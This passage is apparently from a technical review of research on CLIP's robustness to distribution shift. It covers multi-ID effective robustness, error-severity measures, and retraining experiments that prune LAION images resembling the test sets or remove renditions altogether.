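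Training on random subsets of 5% to 50% of each collection produced models with a range of accuracies. Mixtures of ImageNet with YFCC or LAION, with the smaller share ranging from 1% to 50%, produced models between the two groups. Dropping every model below 5% accuracy on ImageNet left 103 models for the comparison with YFCC and 107 for the one with LAION. The regression used all of them, whereas Taori and colleagues used only the ordinary classifiers, so the baseline for the CLIP models depended partly on the CLIP models themselves.

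Neither YFCC nor LAION has class labels, so the group made its ID test sets by matching text to ImageNet's class names. They searched the tags of YFCC images and the whole captions of LAION images, which have no tags. They labelled an image only if its text matched exactly one class. From each class with at least 100 labelled images they held out 50, which gave 22,550 YFCC images in 451 classes and 20,400 LAION images in 408 classes. Every comparison used only the classes present in all of its test sets, so more than half of ImageNet's classes were left out.

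They left out ImageNet-A because accuracy on it bends sharply at the level of a ResNet-50, so a straight line doesn't fit even the ImageNet models. Fitting the plane requires an approximately linear relation within each training source. Many of the fitted models were also small ResNets trained on a fraction of the data, which would have put them at or below the bend. There is therefore no multi-ID effective robustness result for ImageNet-A, on which OpenAI's models do unusually well.

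### Results for the fitted models

The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy under shift that each baseline explains. The line uses ImageNet accuracy alone, and the plane adds accuracy on the YFCC or LAION test set.

| Shifted set | YFCC comparison, line | YFCC comparison, plane | LAION comparison, line | LAION comparison, plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
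| ImageNet-R | 0.879 | 0.965 | 0.216 | 0.982 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.928 | 0.945 | 0.281 | 0.937 |
| ObjectNet | 0.903 | 0.936 | 0.849 | 0.906 |

A second predictor can never lower R² in a least-squares fit, so the small gains in the table mean little by themselves. But the gains on renditions and sketches in the LAION comparison are far too large to dismiss this way. The average prediction error fell from 9.2 to 1.3 points on ImageNet-R and from 7.9 to 2.1 on ImageNet-Sketch. Unlike a single line, a single plane could describe both the ImageNet models and the LAION models on these sets.

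Effective robustness shrank accordingly. The last row gives the ImageNet models from the same comparisons.

| Average effective robustness (points) | YFCC comparison, line | YFCC comparison, plane | LAION comparison, line | LAION comparison, plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP on ImageNetV2 | +1.69 | −0.16 | +1.42 | −0.03 |
| CLIP on ImageNet-R | +3.44 | +1.07 | +9.48 | −0.65 |
| CLIP on ImageNet-Sketch | +1.90 | +0.89 | +8.71 | −1.10 |
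| CLIP on ObjectNet | +3.32 | +1.27 | +4.24 | +1.77 |
| CLIP, all four sets | +2.59 | +0.77 | +5.96 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet models, all four sets | −1.57 | +0.07 | −5.05 | −0.02 |

The single-ID figures understate the usual gap between the two kinds of model because the line was a compromise between them, too high for the ImageNet models and too low for CLIP. The distance between the groups is more informative. In the re-analysis, it shrank from 11.0 points to practically nothing in the LAION comparison and from 4.2 to 0.7 in the YFCC comparison.

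Part of this result follows from geometry. Each group lies roughly on a line when its three accuracies are plotted together, and two parallel lines always share a plane. If the groups' lines are nearly parallel, a plane will fit both whether the gap comes from a mismatch of reference sets, as Shi and colleagues believe, or from a real superiority of CLIP that happens to go along with higher LAION accuracy.

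The mixed models provide a stricter test, because a plane fitted to the other two groups need not pass near them. Shi and colleagues refitted the planes without the mixed models and measured the prediction error on them. In the LAION comparison, the average error on these models rose from 0.51 to 0.54 points on ImageNetV2, from 1.19 to 1.56 on ImageNet-R, from 2.03 to 2.62 on ImageNet-Sketch and from 1.47 to 2.91 on ObjectNet. The average error was still below three points on all four test sets, which suggests that the planes capture a real regularity, at least for models of this size trained on these sources.

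### Models outside the fit

A baseline is more convincing if it predicts the accuracy of models that weren't used to fit it. Shi and colleagues applied theirs to OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 models trained on the full LAION-400M.

| Shifted set | Effective robustness, line | Effective robustness, plane |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | +4.70 | +0.38 |
| ImageNet-R | +39.80 | +7.49 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +38.92 | −1.31 |
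| ObjectNet | +6.94 | −1.35 |
| Average | +22.59 | +1.30 |

The 39.80 and 38.92 in the first column are not good estimates of CLIP's robustness, because they come from the two lines with an R² below 0.3, which fit even their own models poorly. The second column matters more. The OpenCLIP models used a different architecture and about 27 times as many training pairs as the largest CLIP models in the fit, yet the plane's predictions for them were within 1.4 points on three of the four sets.

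The plane's prediction was wrong by 7.5 points on ImageNet-R. The average error was only 1.30 points because two other errors have the opposite sign, and the mean absolute error was 2.63. The leftover 7.5 points could be robustness that the plane does not explain, or they could come from extending a plane fitted to weaker models beyond its range or from the change of architecture. Results from one architecture trained on one dataset are not enough to distinguish these explanations. OpenCLIP models trained on YFCC show a similar pattern. Their average fell from 5.98 to 1.26 points, and the largest remainder was again on ImageNet-R, at 3.12 points.

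SLIP models, which combine CLIP's training with learning from altered copies of the same image, kept more of their advantage. Those trained on YFCC averaged 10.56 points above the line and 3.19 above the plane. Their margin above the plane was 5.75 points on ImageNet-R and 5.02 on ObjectNet. CLIP models the same developers trained on YFCC were 1.34 points below the plane.

On this metric, training on ImageNet's labels does not reduce robustness, whereas the linear-probe and few-shot experiments, which used ImageNet accuracy alone, found that it does. Measured against the plane, the small LAION models had an average effective robustness of 0.00 as zero-shot classifiers. LAION models fine-tuned on ImageNet in the ordinary way averaged 2.01, and those with weights averaged by WiSE-FT averaged 4.68, with 10.21 on ImageNet-Sketch. Shi and colleagues did not draw a definite conclusion about WiSE-FT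 or SLIP. It is unclear what counts as the training distribution of a model whose weights are an average of two sets, or whose training method adds altered images.

### Does the LAION test set absorb the effect?

Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no better effective robustness than standard classifiers. This conclusion depends on LAION accuracy being a fair control, which it may not be, because a test set drawn from LAION will contain some of the drawings and artworks on which CLIP does so well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that LAION-400M is closer than ImageNet's training set to ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, while ImageNet's training set is closer to ImageNet's validation images. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that renditions make up at least 7.9% of a de-duplicated LAION and at least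 0.4% of ImageNet's training images.

Accuracy on a LAION test set is a mediator, a variable on the path from cause to effect. Training on LAION teaches a model to recognise drawn objects, which raises its accuracy on both LAION's test images and ImageNet-Sketch. A regression that holds LAION accuracy fixed removes the part of the benefit that comes from this skill, so it understates how much training on web data improves accuracy on sketches.

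How much it removes is uncertain. If renditions were as common in the LAION test set as in LAION as a whole, they would make up about 1,600 of the 20,400 images, and a model's score would depend mainly on the rest, which would be mostly photographs or mixed cases. But the regression can account for the effect without many sketches in the test set, because the difference between a model's LAION accuracy and its ImageNet accuracy indicates which source it was trained on.

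Shi and colleagues could reply that this is the purpose of the method. An ImageNet classifier gets no credit for robustness when it recognises the kinds of photograph it trained on, so a LAION model should get none for recognising the kinds of drawing it trained on. They acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that ImageNet-Sketch and the other shifted test sets may no longer be out-of-distribution for models with such broad training data. On this view the plane has not hidden a real effect, and the test sets no longer measure robustness to distribution shift for these models.

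Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's advantage to its training distribution, and Shi and colleagues find that the advantage disappears when they account for that distribution. The two groups largely agree about the cause but disagree about whether an advantage that comes from broader training data should count as robustness.

### Private data, automatic labels and small models

Multi-ID evaluation requires a test set from each model's training distribution, so outsiders cannot apply it to models trained on private data. This excludes OpenAI's CLIP, ALIGN and BASIC, the models used for the original claim and its most striking replications. LAION is not a reliable substitute for OpenAI's data, because a LAION model and an OpenAI model with the same architecture and nearly equal ImageNet accuracy differ by up to 10 points on individual shifted sets. The conclusion about CLIP in general is therefore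 extrapolated from YFCC and LAION.

The labels are a weaker point, since a caption can name a class that its picture does not show. Shi and colleagues concede that human labelling could produce a better test set, but argue that the automatic labels already gave reasonable results. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, also searched LAION-400M for ImageNet's class names, and found 21 million captions that contained one. When they then required the caption's meaning to be close to the class's name and dictionary definition, and applied a few smaller filters, 822,000 images in 915 classes remained. Their similarity threshold was deliberately strict, so not all the discarded images were wrong, but matching names alone clearly lets in many doubtful images.

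Errors of this kind might not affect all models equally. If a caption names an object that is hardly visible, a CLIP model may still have learned which pictures tend to carry that word, while an ImageNet classifier has not. LAION's makers also used OpenAI's CLIP to discard pairs whose image and caption matched poorly. Both effects would raise CLIP's accuracy on a LAION test set. The plane would then predict higher accuracy for CLIP on the shifted sets, which would lower CLIP's effective robustness.

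Shirali and Hardt's results support the objection to using ImageNet as the only reference, though they were asking a different question. They tested ImageNet-trained models on their filtered collection, LAIONet, and found accuracies 5 to 12 points below those on ImageNet. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on the two sets differed by only 2%. They caution that CLIP may have had an advantage because its text and image encoders were trained together.

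Shirali and Hardt attribute the drop to how people selected the images. ImageNet's annotators looked at each picture before accepting it, which they argue favoured typical views of an object. LAIONet's images, which they chose by caption alone, were significantly more varied in almost two-thirds of the classes. ImageNetV2 also looked more like LAIONet in versions that included pictures fewer annotators had chosen. ImageNet classifiers therefore have an advantage on ImageNet that depends on its unusually uniform pictures. The baseline line turns this advantage into high expected accuracy on the shifted sets, which ordinary classifiers reach only because the line was fitted to them.

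The fitted models were also weak by the standards of the CLIP literature, since their CLIP encoders were ResNets trained on at most 15 million image-text pairs. Shi and colleagues think the analysis could in principle cover more than two training sources at once, but each additional source would require many more models, and they left that for later work.

The two metrics can rank models differently even when the models share a training source. Shi and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. For the 14 LAION models, with the single-ID metric based on LAION accuracy, τ was 0.65 on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet but −0.49 on ImageNetV2 and −0.27 on ImageNet-Sketch. They therefore recommend the plane for comparing models with different training data and do not intend it to replace the line for models trained on the same data.

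### Accuracy under shift and accuracy beyond expectation

The re-analysis leaves CLIP's raw accuracy untouched. Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, a study by a different group, list scores for an ordinary ResNet-50 and for OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder:

| Test set | Ordinary ResNet-50 | CLIP ResNet-50, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 73.3 | 57.9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 61.0 | 51.1 |
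| ImageNet-Sketch | 23.5 | 33.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.1 | 56.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 1.8 | 21.8 |
| ObjectNet | 31.6 | 39.8 |

CLIP is 15.4 points worse on ImageNet and 20.1 points better on ImageNet-R. These differences don't depend on the baseline used to compute effective robustness. Someone choosing between these two models to classify drawings should take CLIP, whatever its effective robustness.

The dispute is over whether CLIP loses less accuracy under distribution shift than its training would lead us to expect. With ImageNet as the only reference, it loses much less. When LAION is added as a second reference, LAION models on average do not lose less than expected, though the larger ones may on ImageNet-R. The line shows what a developer gains by moving from ImageNet photographs to web data at a given level of ImageNet accuracy. The plane shows whether a web-trained model copes better with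 images outside its own training distribution than an ImageNet model copes with images outside ImageNet.

The 2021 result became famous largely because people read it as evidence that CLIP generalises unusually well, and the re-analysis is a serious objection to that reading. For the models it covers, it shows that an advantage measured from ImageNet accuracy alone does not establish an unusual ability to generalise. It does not prove that CLIP lacks this ability, because accuracy on the LAION test set may partly reflect it, in which case controlling for that accuracy hides part of the effect. Regression on test accuracies cannot separate these possibilities, which would require an experiment that changes the models' training data.

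### Later use and an alternative measure

Researchers who have cited the objection have mostly not switched to the plane. Crabbé and colleagues reported that none of the models stood out when Shi and colleagues also used YFCC as a reference. They still kept ImageNet as their reference, because most zero-shot CLIP models clearly have higher effective robustness than fine-tuned and supervised models when measured against it. That choice is defensible for a study of what distinguishes the two kinds of model, but it means that their outlier features are associated with the single-ID advantage and have not been tested against the multi-ID one. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) still defines effective robustness by the line through standard ImageNet models, and Tu and colleagues extended that older definition to single visual factors.

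*LCA-on-the-Line* agrees that ImageNet accuracy cannot be used to compare ordinary classifiers with CLIP-like models, but objects that the plane requires several evaluation runs. It keeps ImageNet as the only reference and measures the severity of a model's mistakes instead of its accuracy. If a classifier mistakes an ostrich for a crane, it has probably responded to the long legs and neck, which a drawing of an ostrich would also show. If it mistakes the ostrich for a lion, it may have responded to the grass.

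They measure severity with WordNet, which arranges ImageNet's classes in a tree. For a true class y and a wrong prediction y′, the lowest common ancestor (LCA) is the most specific category that contains both. The distance is

D(y′, y) = f(y) − f(LCA(y, y′))

where f is a number that grows as a category becomes more specific. Ostrich and crane share the ancestor "bird", while ostrich and lion meet only at a more general category, so the second mistake has the larger distance. A model's score is the average distance over the images it gets wrong. The ordinary ResNet-50 scores 6.54 and the CLIP ResNet-50 scores 6.33, so CLIP makes more mistakes on ImageNet but milder ones.

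The group tested 36 ordinary vision models and 39 models trained with language, and asked how well each ImageNet measure predicted accuracy on the shifted sets. The table gives R² across all 75 models.

| Predictor, measured on ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.962 | 0.075 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.273 |
| Severity of mistakes | 0.339 | 0.816 | 0.779 | 0.704 | 0.915 |

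The measure can be computed without knowing a model's training data, so it works for OpenAI's models, whose training data is private. It also works on ImageNet-A, which Shi and colleagues had to omit. When the researchers replaced WordNet with class trees built by clustering the image features of existing models, the measure still worked, though less well on most test sets.

The same doubt applies to this measure as to the plane. CLIP-like models tend to make milder mistakes and to have higher accuracy under shift, so any quantity that separates the two families will correlate with accuracy under shift, even if it doesn't explain it. On ImageNetV2, where the two families are closest together, plain accuracy is a far better predictor than this measure.

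## Retraining CLIP after removing images that resemble the test sets

Researchers can directly test how much CLIP's accuracy depends on training images that resemble the test sets by removing those images, retraining CLIP from scratch, and measuring how much its accuracy falls. Radford and colleagues had checked OpenAI's data in 2021 only for duplicates of test images. Fang and colleagues had traced CLIP's robustness to its training distribution but had not identified which property of that distribution was responsible.

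In two studies, a group at the University of Tübingen retrained CLIP after removing images from the public LAION data. In 2023 they removed images that closely resembled individual test images, and CLIP lost little accuracy. In 2024 they removed nearly all drawings, paintings and other renditions, and CLIP's accuracy on such images fell by about half.

### How close LAION is to the test sets

Mayilvahanan and colleagues first needed a number for how alike two images are. They ran each image x through the image encoder of an existing CLIP model, ViT-B/16+, to get a vector f(x), and compared two images by the cosine similarity of their vectors:

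s(x, y) = f(x) · f(y) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(y)‖)

The similarity value falls as the images become less alike in content or style. For each test image, the researchers found the nearest neighbour, the training image with the highest similarity to it.

CLIP was more accurate on test images that had close neighbours in LAION. It correctly classified 35% of the ImageNet-Sketch images whose nearest neighbour had a similarity of about 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a near-copy. This correlation alone does not show that the neighbours helped, because a clean sketch of a common object may have more look-alikes on the web and also be easier for any model to recognise.

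To test how training images that resemble the test sets affect CLIP's accuracy, researchers removed 50, 100 or 150 million images from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without duplicates and near-duplicates, and retrained CLIP each time. Removing the images most similar to a test set lowered accuracy on that set much more than removing the same number at random. Removing the least similar images lowered it only slightly. The researchers also built a training set from the 100 million images most similar to ImageNet's validation set and the five shifted sets. A model trained on it averaged 50.7% accuracy on the six sets, the same as a model trained on all 200 million.

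The images nearest to ImageNet are unlikely to be better training images in general. On MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, removing the training images closest to the ImageNet sets sometimes raised accuracy, and removing the most distant ones sometimes lowered it.

LAION is closer to some of the test sets than ImageNet's training set is, but not to all. The table counts near-duplicates, meaning test images with a training image within a distance of 0.05 in the embedding space. The last column gives the share of test images whose nearest neighbour is in LAION-200M rather than ImageNet's training set.

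| Test set | Near-duplicates in LAION-400M | Near-duplicates in ImageNet's training set | Closer to LAION-200M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,553 (3.1%) | 18 (0.04%) | 97% |
| ImageNet-R | 297 (1.0%) | 104 (0.35%) | 87% |
| ObjectNet | 0 | 0 | 62% |
| ImageNet-A | 5 (0.07%) | 10 (0.13%) | 46% |
| ImageNetV2 | 24 (0.24%) | 10 (0.10%) | 35% |
| ImageNet validation | 70 (0.14%) | 1,336 (2.7%) | 15% |

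The bottom row shows a small advantage for ordinary classifiers, since 2.7% of the validation images have a near-copy in ImageNet's training set. Near-copies are too rare to explain differences of 20 or 30 points, whichever model they favor. A better candidate explanation is the much larger group of highly similar images in CLIP's training set, which are closer to a test image than any ImageNet training image is but need not be copies.

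### Pruning LAION to ImageNet's distance

Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed these images in four steps:

1. They added ImageNet's training images to LAION-200M, with captions of the form "a photo of a [class name]", which gave 201 million images.
2. For every image in a test set, they found the nearest neighbour in ImageNet's training set and noted its similarity.
3. They deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than this limit.
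4. They trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on the remaining images.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ImageNet training photograph closest to a test sketch of an ostrich has a similarity of 0.60. The procedure removes a web copy of the sketch at 0.97 and another ostrich drawing at 0.75. It keeps a cartoon ostrich at 0.55, unless the cartoon is too close to some other test image. As a result, no test image has a closer neighbour in the pruned data than in ImageNet's training set.

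They did this separately for ImageNet's validation set and each of the five shifted sets, then once for all six together. The accuracies below leave out the run for the validation set because that run had little effect.

| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | Sketch | R | V2 | ObjectNet | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M plus ImageNet | – | 68.66 | 50.21 | 72.90 | 59.70 | 43.99 | 23.33 |
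| Pruned for Sketch | 8.34 million | 68.34 | 44.78 | 69.35 | 59.52 | 44.12 | 22.70 |
| Pruned for R | 5.74 million | 68.71 | 46.92 | 69.48 | 59.60 | 45.08 | 23.44 |
| Pruned for V2 | 0.27 million | 68.79 | 50.45 | 72.58 | 59.84 | 45.33 | 23.19 |
| Pruned for ObjectNet | 0.27 million | 68.75 | 50.14 | 72.82 | 59.37 | 43.73 | 22.70 |
| Pruned for A | 0.14 million | 68.85 | 50.25 | 72.44 | 60.05 | 44.43 | 22.99 |
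| Pruned for all six | 12.35 million | 68.05 | 44.12 | 67.88 | 58.61 | 44.39 | 22.15 |

Removing training images that resemble ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on that test set by 5.4 points, and doing the same for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 3.4 points. Accuracy on the other test sets barely changed. Some of the small changes are probably random variation between training runs, because ObjectNet accuracy rose by 1.3 points after removing images that resemble ImageNetV2, which should not improve it.

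Removing training images that resemble ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-R as much as removing those that resemble ImageNet-R did. The two test sets overlap in style, so training on drawings that resemble one also helps with the other.

After pruning, CLIP is still far more accurate on ImageNet-Sketch than an ordinary classifier would be. The sketch-pruned model scores 68.34% on ImageNet, and the line fitted to ordinary ImageNet models predicts about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch for a classifier with that score. The model gets 44.78%, some 30 points more. The margin was about 36 points before pruning, so the highly similar images account for roughly 15% of that margin.

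The figure of 14% may be too low. Mayilvahanan and colleagues list an ordinary ResNet-101 that scores 77.2% on ImageNet and 27.6% on ImageNet-Sketch, and the ordinary ResNet-50 in *LCA-on-the-Line* scores 73.3% and 23.5%. A straight line through these two points on the logit scale gives about 19% on ImageNet-Sketch for a model at 68.34% on ImageNet. The margin would then be 25 points after pruning and 31 before. Two models give only a rough baseline, but most of the advantage remains under either estimate.

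Results are similar when averaged over the five shifted sets. Effective robustness, measured against the line that Crabbé and colleagues fitted, is 21.0 points without pruning and 18.8 points after pruning images that resemble any of the six test sets.

Adding ImageNet's training images made these models less purely zero-shot than OpenAI's and raised their ImageNet accuracy by more than 6 points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment without those images. In the repeat, pruning lowered Sketch accuracy from 48.61% to 43.22% and ImageNet-R accuracy from 72.63% to 68.28%, so the conclusion does not depend on the added images.

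The pruning depends on the similarity measure, because it would miss any image that the encoder wrongly places far from a test sketch. Mayilvahanan and colleagues recomputed the similarities between ImageNet's training set and the test sets with a larger CLIP model, and the new values had correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 with the originals. Both encoders were CLIP models, however, so this check could miss an error they share. The researchers concede that they cannot guarantee they removed every highly similar image.

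### What the pruning left in place

The pruning equalises the distance from each test image to its nearest training image, but not the number of training images just beyond that distance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted the training images that came within 90% of the pruning limit for some test image. For ImageNet-Sketch, they found 8.9 million in the pruned LAION data and 131,087 in ImageNet's training set. For ImageNet-R, they found 7.4 million and 121,160. A model trained on pruned LAION still had 60 to 70 times as many fairly similar images to learn from as one trained on ImageNet.

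Many drawings probably remained in the training data, because pruning removes a sketch only if it is too similar to a particular test image. Sketches of other subjects stay, as do sketches of the same subject in a different style. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues left open whether CLIP could learn to recognise sketches of dogs from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. They had also decided against removing whole styles because they could not define exactly what counts as a sketch. For example, a tattoo or a small drawing on a photographed mug might or might not count.

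A larger team with the same first author, Mayilvahanan, took up that task in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, a spotlight paper at ICLR 2025. The paper distinguishes duplicates of test images from domain contamination, meaning images in the same style as the test set, whatever they depict. Even after pruning for all six test sets, at least 6.4% of the remaining images, or about 12 million, were renditions. LAION-200M had 15.7 million clear renditions before pruning, so only about a quarter of them had been removed.

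### Separating photographs from renditions

To remove the rest, the team needed a classifier that could tell photographs from renditions by their texture. An image counts as natural if it preserves fine-grained texture, even if it is blurry or has a watermark. It counts as a rendition if its textures are flat or simplified, as in sketches, paintings and graphics. A third, ambiguous class covers images that are mainly text and images with elements of both, such as collages or a tattoo on a clearly visible hand.

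One member of the team labelled 19,000 random LAION-200M images, and the team labelled 1,000 images from each of 12 test sets. Two other members relabelled 3,000 of the LAION images, and the majority vote matched the original label for 93% of them.

The team then trained several classifiers, each starting from a CLIP ViT-L/14, on 13,000 of the LAION images and chose the best one for photographs and the best one for renditions. They set each classifier's confidence threshold high enough that 98% of the images it selected from a validation set were correct. At these thresholds, the photograph classifier found only 41% of the photographs in the validation set, and the rendition classifier found only 35% of the renditions.

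Applying the two classifiers to LAION-200M produced the datasets LAION-Natural, with about 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million renditions. The remaining 64% of LAION-200M, including many photographs that scored below the threshold, are in neither dataset.

The test sets also needed cleaning. Among the 1,000 hand-labelled images from ImageNet-R, 22 were natural and 119 ambiguous. ImageNet-Sketch had 49 natural images. The team also used DomainNet, a benchmark of 345 object classes shown as photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles. About a tenth of the hand-labelled images from its painting set were natural. A model trained only on photographs could classify these correctly without being able to recognize paintings, so the team used the two classifiers to build cleaned versions of all the test sets.

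### CLIP trained only on photographs

The main comparison uses four CLIP ViT-B/32 models, each trained from scratch on 57 million images. One was trained on LAION-Natural and one on a random sample of LAION-200M. The other two were trained on versions of LAION-Natural with 13 million and 16 million of the photographs replaced by renditions.

The photograph average covers ImageNet's validation set, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and DomainNet's photographs. The rendition average covers ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and DomainNet's five other styles.

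| Training data | Photographs, standard sets | Renditions, standard sets | Photographs, cleaned sets | Renditions, cleaned sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.88 | 21.98 | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| 13 million renditions mixed in | 37.28 | 40.48 | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| 16 million renditions mixed in | 36.92 | 41.46 | 38.58 | 42.07 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.62 | 40.66 | 36.99 | 39.58 |

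A CLIP model trained without renditions was 18.7 points less accurate on the standard rendition sets than one trained on a random sample, a relative drop of 46%. On the cleaned sets, the relative drop was 55%. Its accuracy on photographs was about the same or better, so the strict selection of training images had not weakened the model in general.

Comparing the mixtures with LAION-Natural isolates the cause more closely, because both mixtures contain as many images as LAION-Natural but reach nearly twice its accuracy on the standard rendition sets.

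The team also computed relative corrected OOD accuracy, which is the accuracy of each photograph-only model divided by that of a model trained on an equally large random sample of LAION-200M. A value of 1 means that removing the renditions did not reduce accuracy. The ratio was about 1 or higher on the cleaned photograph sets and about 0.4 on most of the cleaned rendition sets. It was stable across training sets of 4, 16, 30, 45 and 57 million images.

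Effective robustness fell in the same way. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, models trained on LAION-Natural were much closer to the line of ordinary ImageNet classifiers than models trained on LAION-200M were. The team concludes that CLIP's generalisation falls to a level similar to that of ImageNet-trained models. This is slightly stronger than their discussion, where they acknowledge that CLIP still generalises a little from photographs to renditions.

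ImageNet contains a few renditions, which might have helped the ordinary classifiers that define the line. To check this, the team trained ResNet-50 models on about a million ImageNet images that their classifier had identified as photographs. These models did about as well on every test set as models trained on similar amounts of unfiltered ImageNet data, so ImageNet's renditions contribute almost nothing to the line.

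Training on more photographs did help somewhat with renditions. When the team added renditions to photograph collections of different sizes, models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on the rendition test sets. Adding renditions was still much more efficient than adding photographs.

They also looked for the mixture of renditions and photographs that gave the best accuracy on both. The paper's text gives the best ratio of renditions to photographs as between 1:3 and 1:1, but a figure caption gives it as between 1:1 and 3:1, so the two ranges overlap only at 1:1.

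### Why removing look-alikes cost little and removing a style cost much

The two studies come to different conclusions because they removed different images. The pruning experiment removed 12 million images that closely resembled particular test images but left most of LAION's drawings in place. CLIP lost 12% of its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and 7% on ImageNet-R. The LAION-Natural experiment removed nearly all clear renditions, and the model lost about half of its accuracy on renditions. Training on images in those styles therefore explains much of CLIP's advantage on sketches and artworks, and duplicates and close look-alikes explain little of it.

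The later paper presents its result as a direct challenge to the earlier one, though it mainly challenges the interpretation. In 2023 the group took the accuracy CLIP kept after the similar images were removed as a sign that it uses the scale and diversity of its data to learn more general features. The later experiment shows that much of this accuracy came from renditions still in the training data. The narrower finding, that highly similar images are not the main cause, still stands.

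In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) studied how sketches of one thing help a model recognise sketches of another. They trained small CLIP models on data they could fully control, adding DomainNet images in chosen styles and classes to ImageNet-Captions. They then tested every model on the same sketches of a fixed group of classes.

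| Images added to the mostly natural training data | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5 |
| Sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2 |
| Sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 27.1 |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| Four other styles and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1 |
| Four other styles and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9 |
| Four other styles and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3 |

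The best model trained without sketches of the tested classes reached 36.9%, closing about 70% of the gap between the photograph-only model and the model trained on such sketches. Kempf and colleagues call this compositional generalisation, because the model combines a class it knows from photographs with a style it knows from other classes.

Learning a style from some classes does not reliably help a model recognize other classes in that style. Training on sketches of other DomainNet classes did not help at all, perhaps because the model learned that any sketch must show one of those classes, which were also possible answers in the test. The failure was even clearer with DomainNet's quick doodles. A model trained on several styles correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles in training, but only 1.7% of doodles from other classes.

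Kempf and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the pruning experiment. CLIP may have kept most of its accuracy on sketches because it could combine the remaining sketches with photographs of the missing subjects, though they note that other causes are possible. The comparison is loose because pruning removed only the closest sketches of each subject and left less similar ones in the data. Kempf and colleagues also used training sets of roughly 0.5 to 10 million images, far smaller than LAION-200M.

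### Classifier errors and smaller training sets

The photograph classifier's selections were 98% correct on the validation images and 95% correct on a separate test set. Between 1 and 3 million of the 57 million images in LAION-Natural may therefore not be clear photographs. Any renditions among them would have raised the model's accuracy on renditions, so a perfect classifier would probably have produced a larger drop.

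LAION-Natural excludes ambiguous images as well as renditions, whereas the random sample of LAION-200M includes both. Some of the difference between the models trained on them could come from images that mix photographic and drawn elements, which might help a model connect the two styles. The mixtures show that clear renditions are enough to restore the lost accuracy, but not how much ambiguous images would have contributed without them. The team expects images that mix the two styles to help considerably and leaves the question to later work.

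The study also did not control which objects appear in each dataset. LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition probably contain different proportions of dogs, vehicles and household items. If the renditions showed more of the tested classes than the photographs they replaced, part of the gain from mixing would come from their subjects rather than their style. Accuracy on photographs stayed steady, which is some evidence against a large effect of this kind.

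The experiment's smaller scale limits how far the result extends to OpenAI's models. The largest photograph-only training set was about a seventh the size of OpenAI's. The models trained on it averaged only about 37% accuracy on the photograph sets, and all used the small ViT-B/32 encoder. The team sees no sign that the result would change at larger scales, and the ratio stayed stable between 4 and 57 million images, which supports this view.

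A much larger CLIP model might get more from a small share of drawings than these experiments suggest. Crabbé and colleagues found greater effective robustness in larger encoders trained on the same data, and the photograph-only models needed fewer renditions as their training sets grew. Nobody outside OpenAI can test this possibility on the company's own data.

### ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A

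Neither removal had much effect on the three shifted sets of photographs. The pruning experiment removed fewer than 300,000 images for each, because the nearest images in LAION were hardly closer to these sets than the nearest images in ImageNet. This rules out highly similar images as the source of CLIP's advantage on these sets, at least for the LAION models. In the runs without added ImageNet images, effective robustness on ImageNetV2, measured against the line of Andreassen and colleagues, was 5.0 points before pruning and 5.1 points after pruning for all six test sets.

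Renditions in the training data are not the source of CLIP's effective robustness either. Models trained on LAION-Natural, which contains only photographs, had about the same effective robustness as models trained on LAION-200M, averaged over the three sets. They therefore kept an advantage over ordinary classifiers on unfamiliar photographs.

The experiments do not distinguish between two possible reasons for this. LAION's photographs may teach a model features that carry over to kinds of photograph it has not trained on. Or LAION may already include photographs like those in the test sets, such as objects lying at odd angles in cluttered rooms, in which case the advantage would be another form of domain contamination. Testing the second possibility would require removing every such photograph, which the classifiers that produced LAION-Natural could not do because they sort images by texture.

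ObjectNet might allow such a test, because a classifier could learn to find web photographs with similarly unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. ImageNet-A is less suitable; Mayilvahanan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was unclear how its images form a separable domain.

Multi-ID evaluation covers part of this gap, but not ImageNet-A. The retraining experiments are also least informative on ImageNet-A, because OpenAI's ViT-B/32 is much more accurate there than the LAION-400M model of the same size. Both experiments used LAION data, which probably lacks whatever makes OpenAI's model more accurate.

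## Test sets built to find where CLIP fails

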